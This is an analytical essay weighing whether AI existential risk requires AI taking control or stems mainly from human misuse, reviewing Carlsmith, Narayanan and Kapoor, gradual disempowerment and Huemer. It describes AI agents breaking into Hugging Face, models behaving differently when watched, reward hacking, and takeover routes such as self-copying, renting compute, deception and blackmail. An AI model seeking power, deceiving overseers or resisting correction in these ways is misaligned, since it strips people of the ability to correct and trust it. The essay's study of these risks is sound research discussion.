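# Does existential risk from AI require a way for AI to take control, or does the danger come mainly from human misuse?

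## The claim and its premises

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI leads to human extinction or to a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. As early as 1951, Alan Turing wrote that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI could pose an existential risk. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

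Many people think the real danger is humans using AI to do harm, rather than AI taking control. They argue that today's AI has no means of taking control away from people and could gain one only through a radical scientific breakthrough. Whether they are right depends on several separate claims, which people usually make together but which need quite different evidence.

### The dispute of September 2026

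On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. He had spent about three years in research, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. In *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Huamani (2026) reported that Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in nearly every intellectual field) and warned that such systems would soon "acquire real power and resources". Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

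Evan Hubinger then publicly backed him. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. According to GDN Online, he also called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how a future system would wipe people out. The figure is therefore one well-placed researcher's judgement, which nobody outside can check step by step.

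Some critics criticized the people warning of extinction. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argued that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else, and complained that journalists hardly asked where it came from. Coxon denied that his warning was marketing. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had quit two months before his equity would have vested, which is some evidence that he is sincere but not that he is correct.

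Other columnists blamed people. Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, told readers to worry about the humans, arguing that the AI systems that broke into outside computers that summer were still under the control of handlers who had encouraged them and then stopped watching. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, feared people who would send AI on destructive missions. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blamed reckless laboratories. Hedges (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, said the greatest risk came from the military-contracting capitalists behind the technology.

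All four writers locate the danger in people rather than machines, but they make different points. Franzen is worried about misuse in the strict sense, where someone uses AI to cause harm intentionally. Hiltzik and Newport mostly describe carelessness, and Hedges describes who owns the technology and what kind of politics those owners want. Even if Hiltzik is right on every detail, that gives no reason to think that *deliberate* misuse is the main danger.

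### Two meanings of "control"

People sometimes put the claim as "AI has no control mechanism", and this phrase has two nearly opposite meanings.

The absence of a control mechanism can mean that an AI system has no way to gain power against people's will and keep it, which would be reassuring. It can also mean that people have no dependable way to correct or stop the system, and that would be alarming. The claim examined here uses the first meaning, while much of the safety literature uses the second.

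Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are a clear case of the second. By control they mean the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. They write the gap between AI's capabilities and that capacity as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

and the gap widens whenever capabilities grow faster than the brakes improve. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, as they say themselves, so the formula is shorthand and yields no number. It does show that the two meanings are independent. Hubinger thinks that today's models pose little risk *and* that nobody has worked out how to align their successors, and there is no contradiction in that.

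### The argument in five steps

None of the columnists writes the whole argument out. Put their points in order and it runs roughly like this:

1. AI could itself cause an existential catastrophe only by taking control from people.
2. Today's AI systems have no means of taking control.
3. They could gain one only through a radical scientific breakthrough.
4. People can already do great harm with AI.
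5. So existential risk from AI comes mainly from misuse.

Sceptics took step 1 from the people they are arguing with. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists gaps in the standard case for worry, in which superhuman AI gradually comes to control the future by accruing power and resources. Coxon's language about power and resources is similar. Sceptics can fairly attack the danger where its best-known advocates put it, but that attack does not address any other routes to an existential outcome.

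The usual argument for step 2 is about AI's physical limits. According to Neuroscience News, Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology says that AI could escape human control only if it had something like robots to carry out its commands, plus a power source and infrastructure to maintain itself. He adds that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does the wrong thing. Many researchers who worry about AI accept step 2, or something near it, but reject the next one.

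Newport states step 3 most bluntly: nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, it may be impossible, and if it is possible, it will still take many key innovations, because making language models bigger will not be enough. People who hold the opposing view concede much of this. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher with over fifteen years in the field grants that current models need extraordinary amounts of data and learn only superficially once training ends, but denies that these weaknesses limit the risk much, since the models' ability to steer events may keep growing anyway. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, goes further. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*) that there is a 1 in 3 chance that, with no slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could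 exist within a year.

Part of this disagreement is about who will do the innovating. Newport reasons that many missing innovations mean a long wait. Christiano and Hubinger expect, or at least fear, that AI systems will soon do much of the research that improves AI, an idea Newport calls a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s. If the idea is true, step 3 could be correct and still offer little comfort, because a radical breakthrough might be needed and still arrive quickly. The argument therefore has to show both that a breakthrough is needed and that it is far away.

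It also needs a premise about motive, which the five steps leave out. An AI system might have the means to take control and never use them. Franzen relies on this. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people would have other powerful AI systems on their side if he is wrong. He could therefore reach step 5 without steps 2 and 3. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, also doubts the motive. He writes that machines are not trying to take over now and will not be soon (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).

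Step 5 does not follow from steps 1 to 4, because the "great harm" in step 4 is far short of an existential catastrophe. Suppose steps 1 to 4 are all true, but the worst a malicious person could do with AI is cause a disaster from which humanity recovers. It would follow that existential risk from AI is at present very small from every source, but not that it comes mainly from misuse. Supporting step 5 requires showing that misuse can cause an existential catastrophe. Even then, the argument covers only a hostile AI and a hostile person, so it leaves out harms that nobody intends and that need no machine takeover.

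### Three endpoints

"Existential" covers more than everyone dying. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three outcomes:

- **Human extinction.** No living member of the species remains.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse.** People may survive, but humanity permanently loses the capacity it would need to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent disempowerment.** Humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over its own future, along with any realistic way of getting it back. People might remain numerous and rich.

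Each outcome needs a different argument. Extinction would have to kill everyone, including small populations in remote places that depend little on modern infrastructure, so a process that wrecks the world economy and kills billions is not enough. The hard part of predicting irreversible collapse is explaining why the survivors could never rebuild. Disempowerment requires no disaster, but anyone who predicts it must explain why people could not reverse the arrangement later, when they saw what they had given up.

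Sienicki and Sienicki put the relation between these outcomes into a short piece of probability. Let $C$ be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and let $E$ be the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ and not } C)$$

where $Q$ is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints given that the catastrophe happens. With invented numbers: if the catastrophe has a 10% chance, and humanity would come through it with 95% probability, the first term is half of one percent. The second term covers futures in which people lose their influence with no catastrophe along the way. Nobody may drop that term without assuming that its probability is zero, and people who argue only about killer machines drop it all the time.

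How plausible the five steps seem depends on the endpoint. If the endpoint is extinction, step 1 is fairly plausible, since people would resist, and an AI system that killed all of them would presumably have to overpower them. Marcus supposes, for argument's sake, that machines have the motive and the intelligence and that nobody can unplug them, and he still asks how extinction would follow. That is a good question, but it doesn't count against disempowerment as an endpoint, and Marcus himself regards the concentration of power in AI companies as highly dangerous.

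Step 1 looks weak if the endpoint is disempowerment. Governments and firms could hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until the people nominally in charge could no longer change course. The AI systems would not have taken control themselves. Step 2 might be true in such a world, but it would protect no one.

The argument about misuse also changes, because few people would want to use AI to kill everyone, but the ambition to rule permanently is much more familiar. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the existential outcomes, so the case for step 5 is stronger for this outcome than for extinction.

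Writers often choose which outcome to count without much comment. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explicitly uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. He estimates that if mathematicians could cut the probability by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The calculation is reasonable for extinction, but it would count no loss from a future in which eight billion people live comfortably and decide nothing.

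### Misuse, misalignment, accident and structural risk

Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by what is mainly responsible for them: people, the AI system itself, or the way many systems and institutions interact.

*Misuse* is harm that a person intends. For example, a fraudster might use voice-cloning software, which works as designed, to phone a grandmother in her grandson's voice and ask for money.

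*Misalignment* occurs when an AI system pursues aims or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. Mueller's example is a boat-racing video game in which the AI found that it could score more points by going in circles than by winning. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for scoring well in a way the designers did not have in mind. Mueller treats this behavior as a fixable glitch, and he is surely right about a boat in a game. But the example doesn't show whether people could stop and fix a much more capable system with the same kind of fault.

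An *accident* involves no harmful intention or misdirected aim, as when a navigation app sends a driver to a closed bridge because its map is out of date. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as something that makes every other risk worse rather than as a separate category.

*Structural risk*, also called systemic risk, is harm that arises from competition, dependence or institutions, with no single culprit. For example, applicants use AI to write hundreds of job applications, so employers use AI to reject them, and applicants respond by sending more. This cycle leaves everyone worse off, and no one can end it alone.

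Real events seldom fit a single category. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit cleanly into any category. The most important overlap for this argument is the mixed case, where a person's harmful or careless choice and unintended AI behaviour both contribute. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, for instance, Hiltzik could point to the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic could point out that no one had asked the agents to do it.

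Hiltzik would object to the category, since he writes that everything AI does comes down at some level to human activity. That is true in the sense that people build the systems and switch them on. But it is true of every possible AI disaster, including a complete machine takeover, so it cannot show that a takeover is unlikely. It also obscures a practical difference between misuse and a system misbehaving on its own. Screening out malicious customers would stop some fraudsters, but not a system that misbehaves while its own developers are testing it.

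### Which evidence bears on which step

Step 1 depends on whether people could permanently lose their influence without an opponent taking it from them. That is partly a philosophical question and partly a question about how institutions behave once they depend on machines, so no laboratory test will settle it.

Step 2 is an empirical question. Capability tests measure what a system can do when someone instructs or helps it. Incidents add to this evidence because, unlike tests, they involve real computers and real defenders. But a break-in is evidence about gaining access, and taking control also requires keeping it when people try to get it back.

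The relevant studies for the missing premise about motive are behaviour tests, which record what a system chooses to do when it has options. The OpenAI researcher who wrote the personal statement thinks these tests are becoming less useful. Models have become good at detecting when people are watching, so a model may look aligned in a test and act differently elsewhere. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence each year, though bad behaviour is still informative.

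Step 3 is a prediction. Measured progress is the most direct evidence on it, followed by forecasts. Surveys of expert opinion on extinction are considerably less direct, because they record what people believe and not how extinction would happen. The same applies to Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent and Christiano's of 1 in 3.

Records of crimes and attacks can establish step 4, as can trials of uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with the tools they already had. Step 5 also requires scenario studies of what someone trying to end humanity would have to accomplish, and a comparison of misuse with the alternatives that uses the same endpoint and time period. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one link in a chain does not support the whole chain. This applies both to inferring that AI could hold power because an agent escaped from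 a test and to inferring that misuse could end humanity because many frauds succeeded.

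## Philosophical arguments about whether AI must take control to be an existential danger

The first two steps of the sceptics' argument are that AI could cause an existential catastrophe only by taking control from people, and that today's AI has no means of doing so. The usual defence of the second step is that AI depends on electricity that people control. There is a better defence, which would still hold if AI became far more capable.

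### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give this defence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The defence depends on separating capability, or how well a system performs tasks, from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. An AI system that designs excellent bridges is capable, but whoever can get a bridge built has the power.

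Narayanan and Kapoor describe the standard worry as a chain in which AI becomes more capable, so it gains more power, so people lose control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. In their view, people who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step, from capability to power, and hope to make very powerful systems behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that much power. Their argument therefore doesn't require a radical breakthrough to be far away, since people would still hold the power after a breakthrough in capability.

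Part of their case is that modern people have vastly more power than their distant ancestors, with much the same brains, because they have better tools. AI is another tool, so the relevant contest is between an AI system and people who have AI systems of their own. In chess, a human partner adds almost nothing to the machine, but they expect few real tasks to be like chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Forecasting contests open to both people and machines can test the first prediction, and the argument would be a good deal weaker if that prediction failed.

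The rest of their case is about how organisations adopt technology. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let a similar system make important decisions. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. People can also keep control of a system without approving its every action, by monitoring it, giving it only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically.

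This is probably the best case for step 2, but it has gaps, some of which Narayanan and Kapoor point out themselves. They concede that markets and regulators did too little about the harms of social media, which are much harder to trace to a culprit than a car crash is. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. Trials in low-stakes settings would catch a clumsy system more reliably than one that behaved well until it had power. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, because AI also helps to detect deception and developers can inspect a system's internals. They may be right, but that depends on unfinished research. Finally, they call their view a prescription as well as a description and a prediction, and their sensible advice that people should stay in control is not evidence that people will follow it.

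### Pulling the plug

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that people can simply switch AI off. Today's AI needs a lot of electricity, hardware and maintenance. People supply all of this around the clock, and they turn off a system if they become unhappy with it. Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could get its own electricity, spare parts and air-conditioned warehouse with armed guards, but thinks we are nowhere close to that.

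For today's systems this is mostly right. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that shutdown works well when a model runs on known machines. They add that people must notice the danger in time, find the components responsible and stop them without causing something worse. Suppose a bank routes every payment through one AI system and has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work without it. The bank could legally switch the system off, but its customers would then not get their wages. Switching it off also does nothing about messages that people have already acted on, or about output that other systems have already used.

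Gyges's test is also too strict, because an AI system can need people's labour without needing their informed consent. Just as a fraudster can buy electricity without owning a power station, an AI system with money and a plausible identity could rent computers from a company that didn't know who its customer was.

The unplugging argument is much stronger against a system that people have found out about, because power companies and data centres could then refuse to serve it. To survive that, the system would need infrastructure that runs without people, or some way to make shutting it down do more harm than people would accept. The physical dependence that Gyges describes is therefore mainly an obstacle to keeping power in the open, rather than to gaining it by stealth.

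### Checkpoints

A related argument is that people would have many chances to stop before things went wrong. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assemble it from remarks by several well-known sceptics. They list five checkpoints at which people could intervene:

- deciding whether to build a superintelligence at all
- deciding whether to give up control of the resources it needs
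- developing a fully automated economy
- giving it access to weapons of mass destruction
- shutting it down once it becomes threatening

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity for as long as it depended on people, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, though he is mostly concerned about malicious use.

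The argument shows at most that people *could* prevent the catastrophe, not that they would. Several checkpoints also offer less protection than they seem to if one cause can defeat them all. In a hypothetical case where each of five checkpoints has an 80% chance of stopping the danger and they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about 0.03% (0.2⁵). If a single cause, such as a race between rival countries, means they always fail together, the chance is 20%.

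Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints offer almost no protection against a superintelligence, because it could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, and store copies of itself in many places before people tried to shut it down. But their argument for these abilities rests largely on defining superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. A system could be much better than people at many things and still face markets that nobody can predict and networks that other AI systems defend, in which case the later checkpoints would offer some protection.

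Their objection to the first checkpoint doesn't depend on such an extreme opponent. To refuse to build a dangerous AI, people must recognise the danger and cooperate. Developers have repeatedly failed to predict what new models could do. Cooperation has also failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months, and none of them did. This is decent evidence of how laboratories respond to a warning, but weaker evidence of how governments would respond to a disaster.

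### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the path from AI development to AI takeover into stages and gives each a probability. This partly answers sceptics, who often complain that nobody explains how AI would take control. The argument concerns "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

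| Premise, by the year 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold |
|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, yet look attractive to use, are much easier to build than systems that would not. | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
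| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls the figures unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

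The numbers are better for showing where people disagree than for measuring the risk. If APS systems are impossible before 2070, the estimated risk is zero. But if they arrived tomorrow and nothing else changed, it would rise only from about 5% to about 8%, because most of the doubt is about the later premises. Someone who rejects the sceptics' third step, that AI needs a distant breakthrough, would still have to defend most of Carlsmith's argument.

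Premises 3 and 4 supply the motive missing from the sceptics' five steps. They rely on what philosophers call *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things, including power, are useful for almost any goal. An AI system whose goal is to keep a factory running could do that better if it had a larger budget and nobody could switch it off. It would therefore have a reason to seek power even if it didn't hate anyone or value power for its own sake.

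*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) shows that both premises depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with many goals. If that is true, many systems will seek power (premise 4), and developers will struggle to find useful goals for which power would be no help (premise 3). Doubts about instrumental convergence therefore lower the probability of both premises. Halving both probabilities cuts the total to a quarter, or about 1.3%. Mathematicians have shown that the best strategies in some simplified decision problems tend to keep options open or gain power. But as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, this doesn't show that trained AI systems would follow those strategies.

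Carlsmith has to answer Narayanan and Kapoor at premise 5, the step in his argument from AI systems being capable to their holding lasting power. He describes many ordinary ways a system might gain power, such as breaking into computers, earning or stealing money, renting computing power, influencing politics, taking over automated factories, or paying, deceiving and blackmailing people. Humanity could also lose power to many competing AI systems rather than to a single one.

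He also describes the obstacles. Hacking would have to beat the defences of the time, which other AI systems might help to run. Chip factories cost billions of dollars. New technology often needs laboratories and physical experiments, which are hard to hide. He thinks people would quite likely contain AI systems that had done a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times that of Hurricane Katrina. Governments could ban certain products or agree international rules. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and people have mostly refrained from human cloning.

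Carlsmith argues that correction might fail permanently because a power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to correct it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist. The system might leave so many copies of itself that people could remove them all only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Early warnings might not help enough. Developers who penalise a system for lying could teach it to tell only lies that they fail to detect. Carlsmith's example of a warning that people did not act on adequately is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the problem is still getting worse.

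This makes it plausible that people would fail for a long time, but permanent failure is a much stronger claim. Carlsmith considers arrangements in which people share power with AI systems they cannot remove. He doubts these arrangements would be stable, because systems with long-term goals would keep trying to increase their share. This is a reason to expect things to get worse, but it doesn't show that people could never recover.

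### Human-level systems in large numbers

The checkpoints debate was mostly about a single mind far more intelligent than any person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being that intelligent. If AI systems had roughly human skills, sought to disempower humanity and were at least about as numerous as people, the result would be a "civilization-level problem". Similarly, a second human population that appeared within a few years and wanted to disempower the first would be dangerous even if its members were only of average intelligence.

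Large numbers of AI systems are conceivable because software is easy to copy. Each new human expert takes decades to educate, whereas people can run another copy of a trained AI model without training it again. The copies still need hardware, memory and energy, so their number would depend on the available computing power. If Karnofsky is right, the breakthrough in step 3 would only have to produce AI that matched ordinary people across a wide range of work, not a superintelligence, provided there were enough copies.

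Karnofsky's argument assumes that the AI systems all pursue the same goal. Eight billion people also have roughly human skills, but they rarely act together. Carlsmith thinks copies of a single system might coordinate and share information much better than human groups. Sienicki and Sienicki are more doubtful, because coordination between copies may be unreliable and copies of the same model may share the same weaknesses, so that one flaw affects them all. People would presumably have AI systems on their side as well, and Franzen relies on this point. Karnofsky's argument shows what a large, united and hostile population of AI systems could do, but it leaves open whether one would ever exist.

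Its weakest point is again how the systems would stay in power. They would still need electricity after winning. Copies that can write software but can't repair an electrical transformer would still depend on the people they had defeated, and would have to force them to work. With capable robots, the AI population could do its own maintenance, and Gyges's warehouse would no longer need human staff.

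### A combination of properties

Sienicki and Sienicki break the "means of taking control" into conditions, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree. This is better than thinking of it as a single device that AI lacks now but might acquire later, and neither Carlsmith nor Karnofsky describes such a device.

| Condition | A low degree | A high degree |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does one narrow task well | Has many abilities that support one another |
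| Autonomy | Answers a question and stops | Chooses steps, acts, checks the results and continues without approval |
| Access | Runs in an isolated test environment | Uses tools and operational systems, or influences people who act on its advice |
| Persistence | Ends with the conversation | Keeps memories and runs for long periods |
| Strategic competence | Fails when someone opposes it | Anticipates opposition and changes its plans |
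| Weak safeguards | People detect and stop dangerous actions | People notice too late, or cannot intervene |

They summarise the danger from a misaligned system acting on its own as

$$\rho_{\text{auto}} = f_{\text{auto}}(C, A, X, P, S, M_{\text{a}}, W)$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ autonomy, $X$ access, $P$ persistence and $S$ strategic competence. $M_{\text{a}}$ is how far the system's behaviour departs from what people intended, and $W$ is the weakness of the safeguards. They don't specify the function $f_{\text{auto}}$, so nobody can calculate anything with it. It does separate means from motive, since a system could score highly on the first five and pose little danger of this kind because $M_{\text{a}}$ was close to zero.

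An AI system can be dangerous without meeting all of the conditions. A single drastic action does not require persistence, and a malicious user can do great harm with a system that has little autonomy. A narrow ability can also matter a great deal if someone connects the AI to an important system.

On this view, "today's AI has no means of taking control" is a claim about a total. It may well be true, because taking control from everyone and keeping it would require high levels of several properties at once, as well as weak defences. But today's systems could still have some of these properties, and the total could differ between systems. The same model could be harmless in a sealed test environment and much more dangerous with access to a company's computers.

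Step 3 also looks different, because part of the gap between today's AI and a means of taking control depends on human decisions rather than scientific progress. Better strategic competence may require new research, but an operator can often give an AI more autonomy, access and persistence just by changing some settings, supplying a password and leaving the system running. People can also weaken safeguards to save money. Sceptics can take some comfort from this, since people can also decide to keep the permissions narrow.

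### Losing influence without a seizure

Step 1 claims that AI would have to take control to be an existential danger. Whether this is true depends on what "taking control" means. If it means a hostile seizure, a gradual handover of decisions to AI would be a counterexample. If it means any process that leaves AI systems in charge, step 1 is much easier to defend, but step 2 is harder to defend, because AI could then take control just by being so useful that people hand over their decisions.

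*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a handover might go. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well today, but not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by being necessary, because somebody has to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army. If AI does these things instead, both kinds of influence shrink.

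In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has been around 60% of it for over a century. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because they do useful work. If AI did nearly all of that work, far less money would go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. A company that insisted on careful human oversight would tend to lose to competitors that did not. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so making individual systems obedient would not solve the problem.

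Governments might also become less responsive to their citizens if they lived on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes from their people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the example of states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. One remedy, sharing out the profits of AI as an income for everyone, would protect people from poverty but leave them dependent on the state that paid it.

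Their case for permanence rests mainly on force. Even totalitarian governments have relied on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, and have ruled populations that can revolt. AI surveillance and automated security forces could remove both checks. By the time citizens objected, they would have no labour to withhold and no realistic prospect of rebellion. Narayanan and Kapoor set military AI aside, so their confidence in human control doesn't directly answer this argument.

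This argument has a gap, however, because somebody presumably commands the automated forces. If a small group of people does, most of humanity has lost its influence to other people, not to AI systems. For humanity as a whole to lose control, the rulers must lose it too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that politicians will increasingly rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is, until the important decisions have little connection to citizens or politicians. This could happen, but it is a further step, and rulers who care about their own power have good reason to resist it.

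Ordinary people might resist as well. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes such scenarios for including plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows them down. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which is not how societies usually behave. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Similarly, fear of what AI might become could produce political conflict and change the course of AI development long before the feared systems exist.

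Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate to resist. They reply that companies replacing workers with AI would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. People who resist have a great deal of leverage while the economy still needs workers and the army still needs soldiers, but very little afterwards. If adoption takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect from the history of electricity, people would have more time to act while they still have that leverage.

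Competition between countries could also make the arrangement last, because a country that put people back in charge might fall behind one that didn't. But this pressure would last only as long as the competition, which an international agreement could end. To show that disempowerment would be permanent, someone would have to explain why no such agreement could ever be reached, and nobody has done so convincingly.

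### Accumulated damage

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that catastrophe can happen without a takeover. She distinguishes *decisive* risk, the conventional picture in which a superintelligence causes a sudden, overwhelming event, from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms that people usually class as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold.

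Her scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations. Together they wear down a society's ability to cope with shocks, until some event sets off a collapse. A cyberattack that a stable country would survive might bring down one whose citizens no longer believed official warnings and whose economy was already failing.

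*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups Kasirzadeh's idea with gradual disempowerment under "gradual loss of control", a type of unintentional risk involving many actors. But Kasirzadeh predicts a breakdown that everyone would notice, whereas gradual disempowerment could be complete while the shops were full and the economy was growing.

It is even harder to show that a collapse would be permanent. A threshold explains how many small harms could lead to one large disaster, but not why the damage would last forever. People have often repaired distrust and bad institutions over generations. And a collapse that cut off the electricity would also shut down the AI systems, at least while they depend on human infrastructure as heavily as Gyges says.

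Narayanan and Kapoor take many of these harms very seriously but think they are unlikely to be existential. They also observe that Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on hostile people, such as cyberattackers. Her scenario counts against step 1, because no AI system has to take control, but it also gives some support to the view that the danger comes mainly from people.

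## Philosophical arguments that human misuse is the greater danger

The sceptics' first four steps don't establish step 5, their conclusion that existential risk from AI comes mainly from misuse. The sceptics need a separate reason to fear people more than machines, and philosophers have offered several.

### Huemer on people who want to destroy

The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, argues that the biggest threat to human survival is people who would deliberately wipe out humanity. He thinks we are lucky that nuclear weapons are expensive and difficult to make, because somebody would use a cheap, widely available technology that could destroy the species. Very few people are evil or deranged enough to do this, but we know that such people exist, while we do not know that killer computers do. His example is the terrorist group ISIS, which he believes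 would immediately use a technology that could kill every Jew in the world.

Some arithmetic shows why the price of the technology matters so much. Suppose that one person in a million would end the world given the chance, and that $n$ people picked at random have the means. The chance that at least one of them would do it is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n$$

which is about 0.1% for a thousand people and over 99.99% for ten million. The one in a million is invented, but on any such figure the danger depends heavily on how many people can get hold of the means. Huemer's claim is conditional, though. He doesn't show that AI is such a technology or will supply one, and step 5 needs that.

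Huemer worries less about AI itself. He imagines someone in a room with a book of 175 billion numbers, who spends a million years multiplying and adding, and unknowingly works out a chatbot's reply to a question. That person wouldn't understand the question, and Huemer sees no reason to think that a computer doing the same sums would. He concludes that today's AI has no desires, and argues that without them it would be very unlikely to exterminate humanity, because that would take a complicated plan with a counter-measure for everything people did to survive. The self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, as she walked her bicycle across a road, failed to brake but didn't swerve to follow her.

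This confuses wanting a result with being good at bringing it about. Huemer himself says that the chess program AlphaZero would beat the champion Magnus Carlsen almost every time. Out of an enormous number of possible games, AlphaZero finds ones that end in checkmate, and it can counter nearly everything its opponent tries. We can predict that Carlsen will lose without settling whether AlphaZero wants to win.

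If people did build AI with real desires, Huemer expects that those desires would probably be kind. He points out that people are vastly smarter than ants but haven't tried to exterminate them, and he says that highly intelligent people are less inclined than others to hurt anyone. The ant comparison is not very reassuring, because people kill ants without wishing them harm, for example when they build a car park over a nest. Huemer concedes that people have often enslaved one another and that they treat animals horribly, so he wants designers to model AI on the best people they know. Alignment researchers are trying to find out whether designers could do that reliably.

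In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss a more careful argument for optimism about AI's motives. Sharadin (2024) objects to the idea that AI would seek power because power helps with most goals. Some power may help, but it doesn't follow that extreme power helps more than a moderate amount, and trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks. An AI running a bakery, for example, might do best by concentrating on baking. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior AI, and that extreme power does seem to help more than moderate power with many open-ended goals, such as "maximise pleasure", as opposed to limited ones, such as "have fun tonight". They call this discussion somewhat speculative and accept that systems with limited goals might be less dangerous. But they add that if superintelligent aliens able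 to annihilate humanity were on their way to Earth, it would be little comfort to learn that every argument about the aliens' motives was flawed. They are right, but this doesn't help us decide whether the aliens would be more dangerous than human groups such as ISIS.

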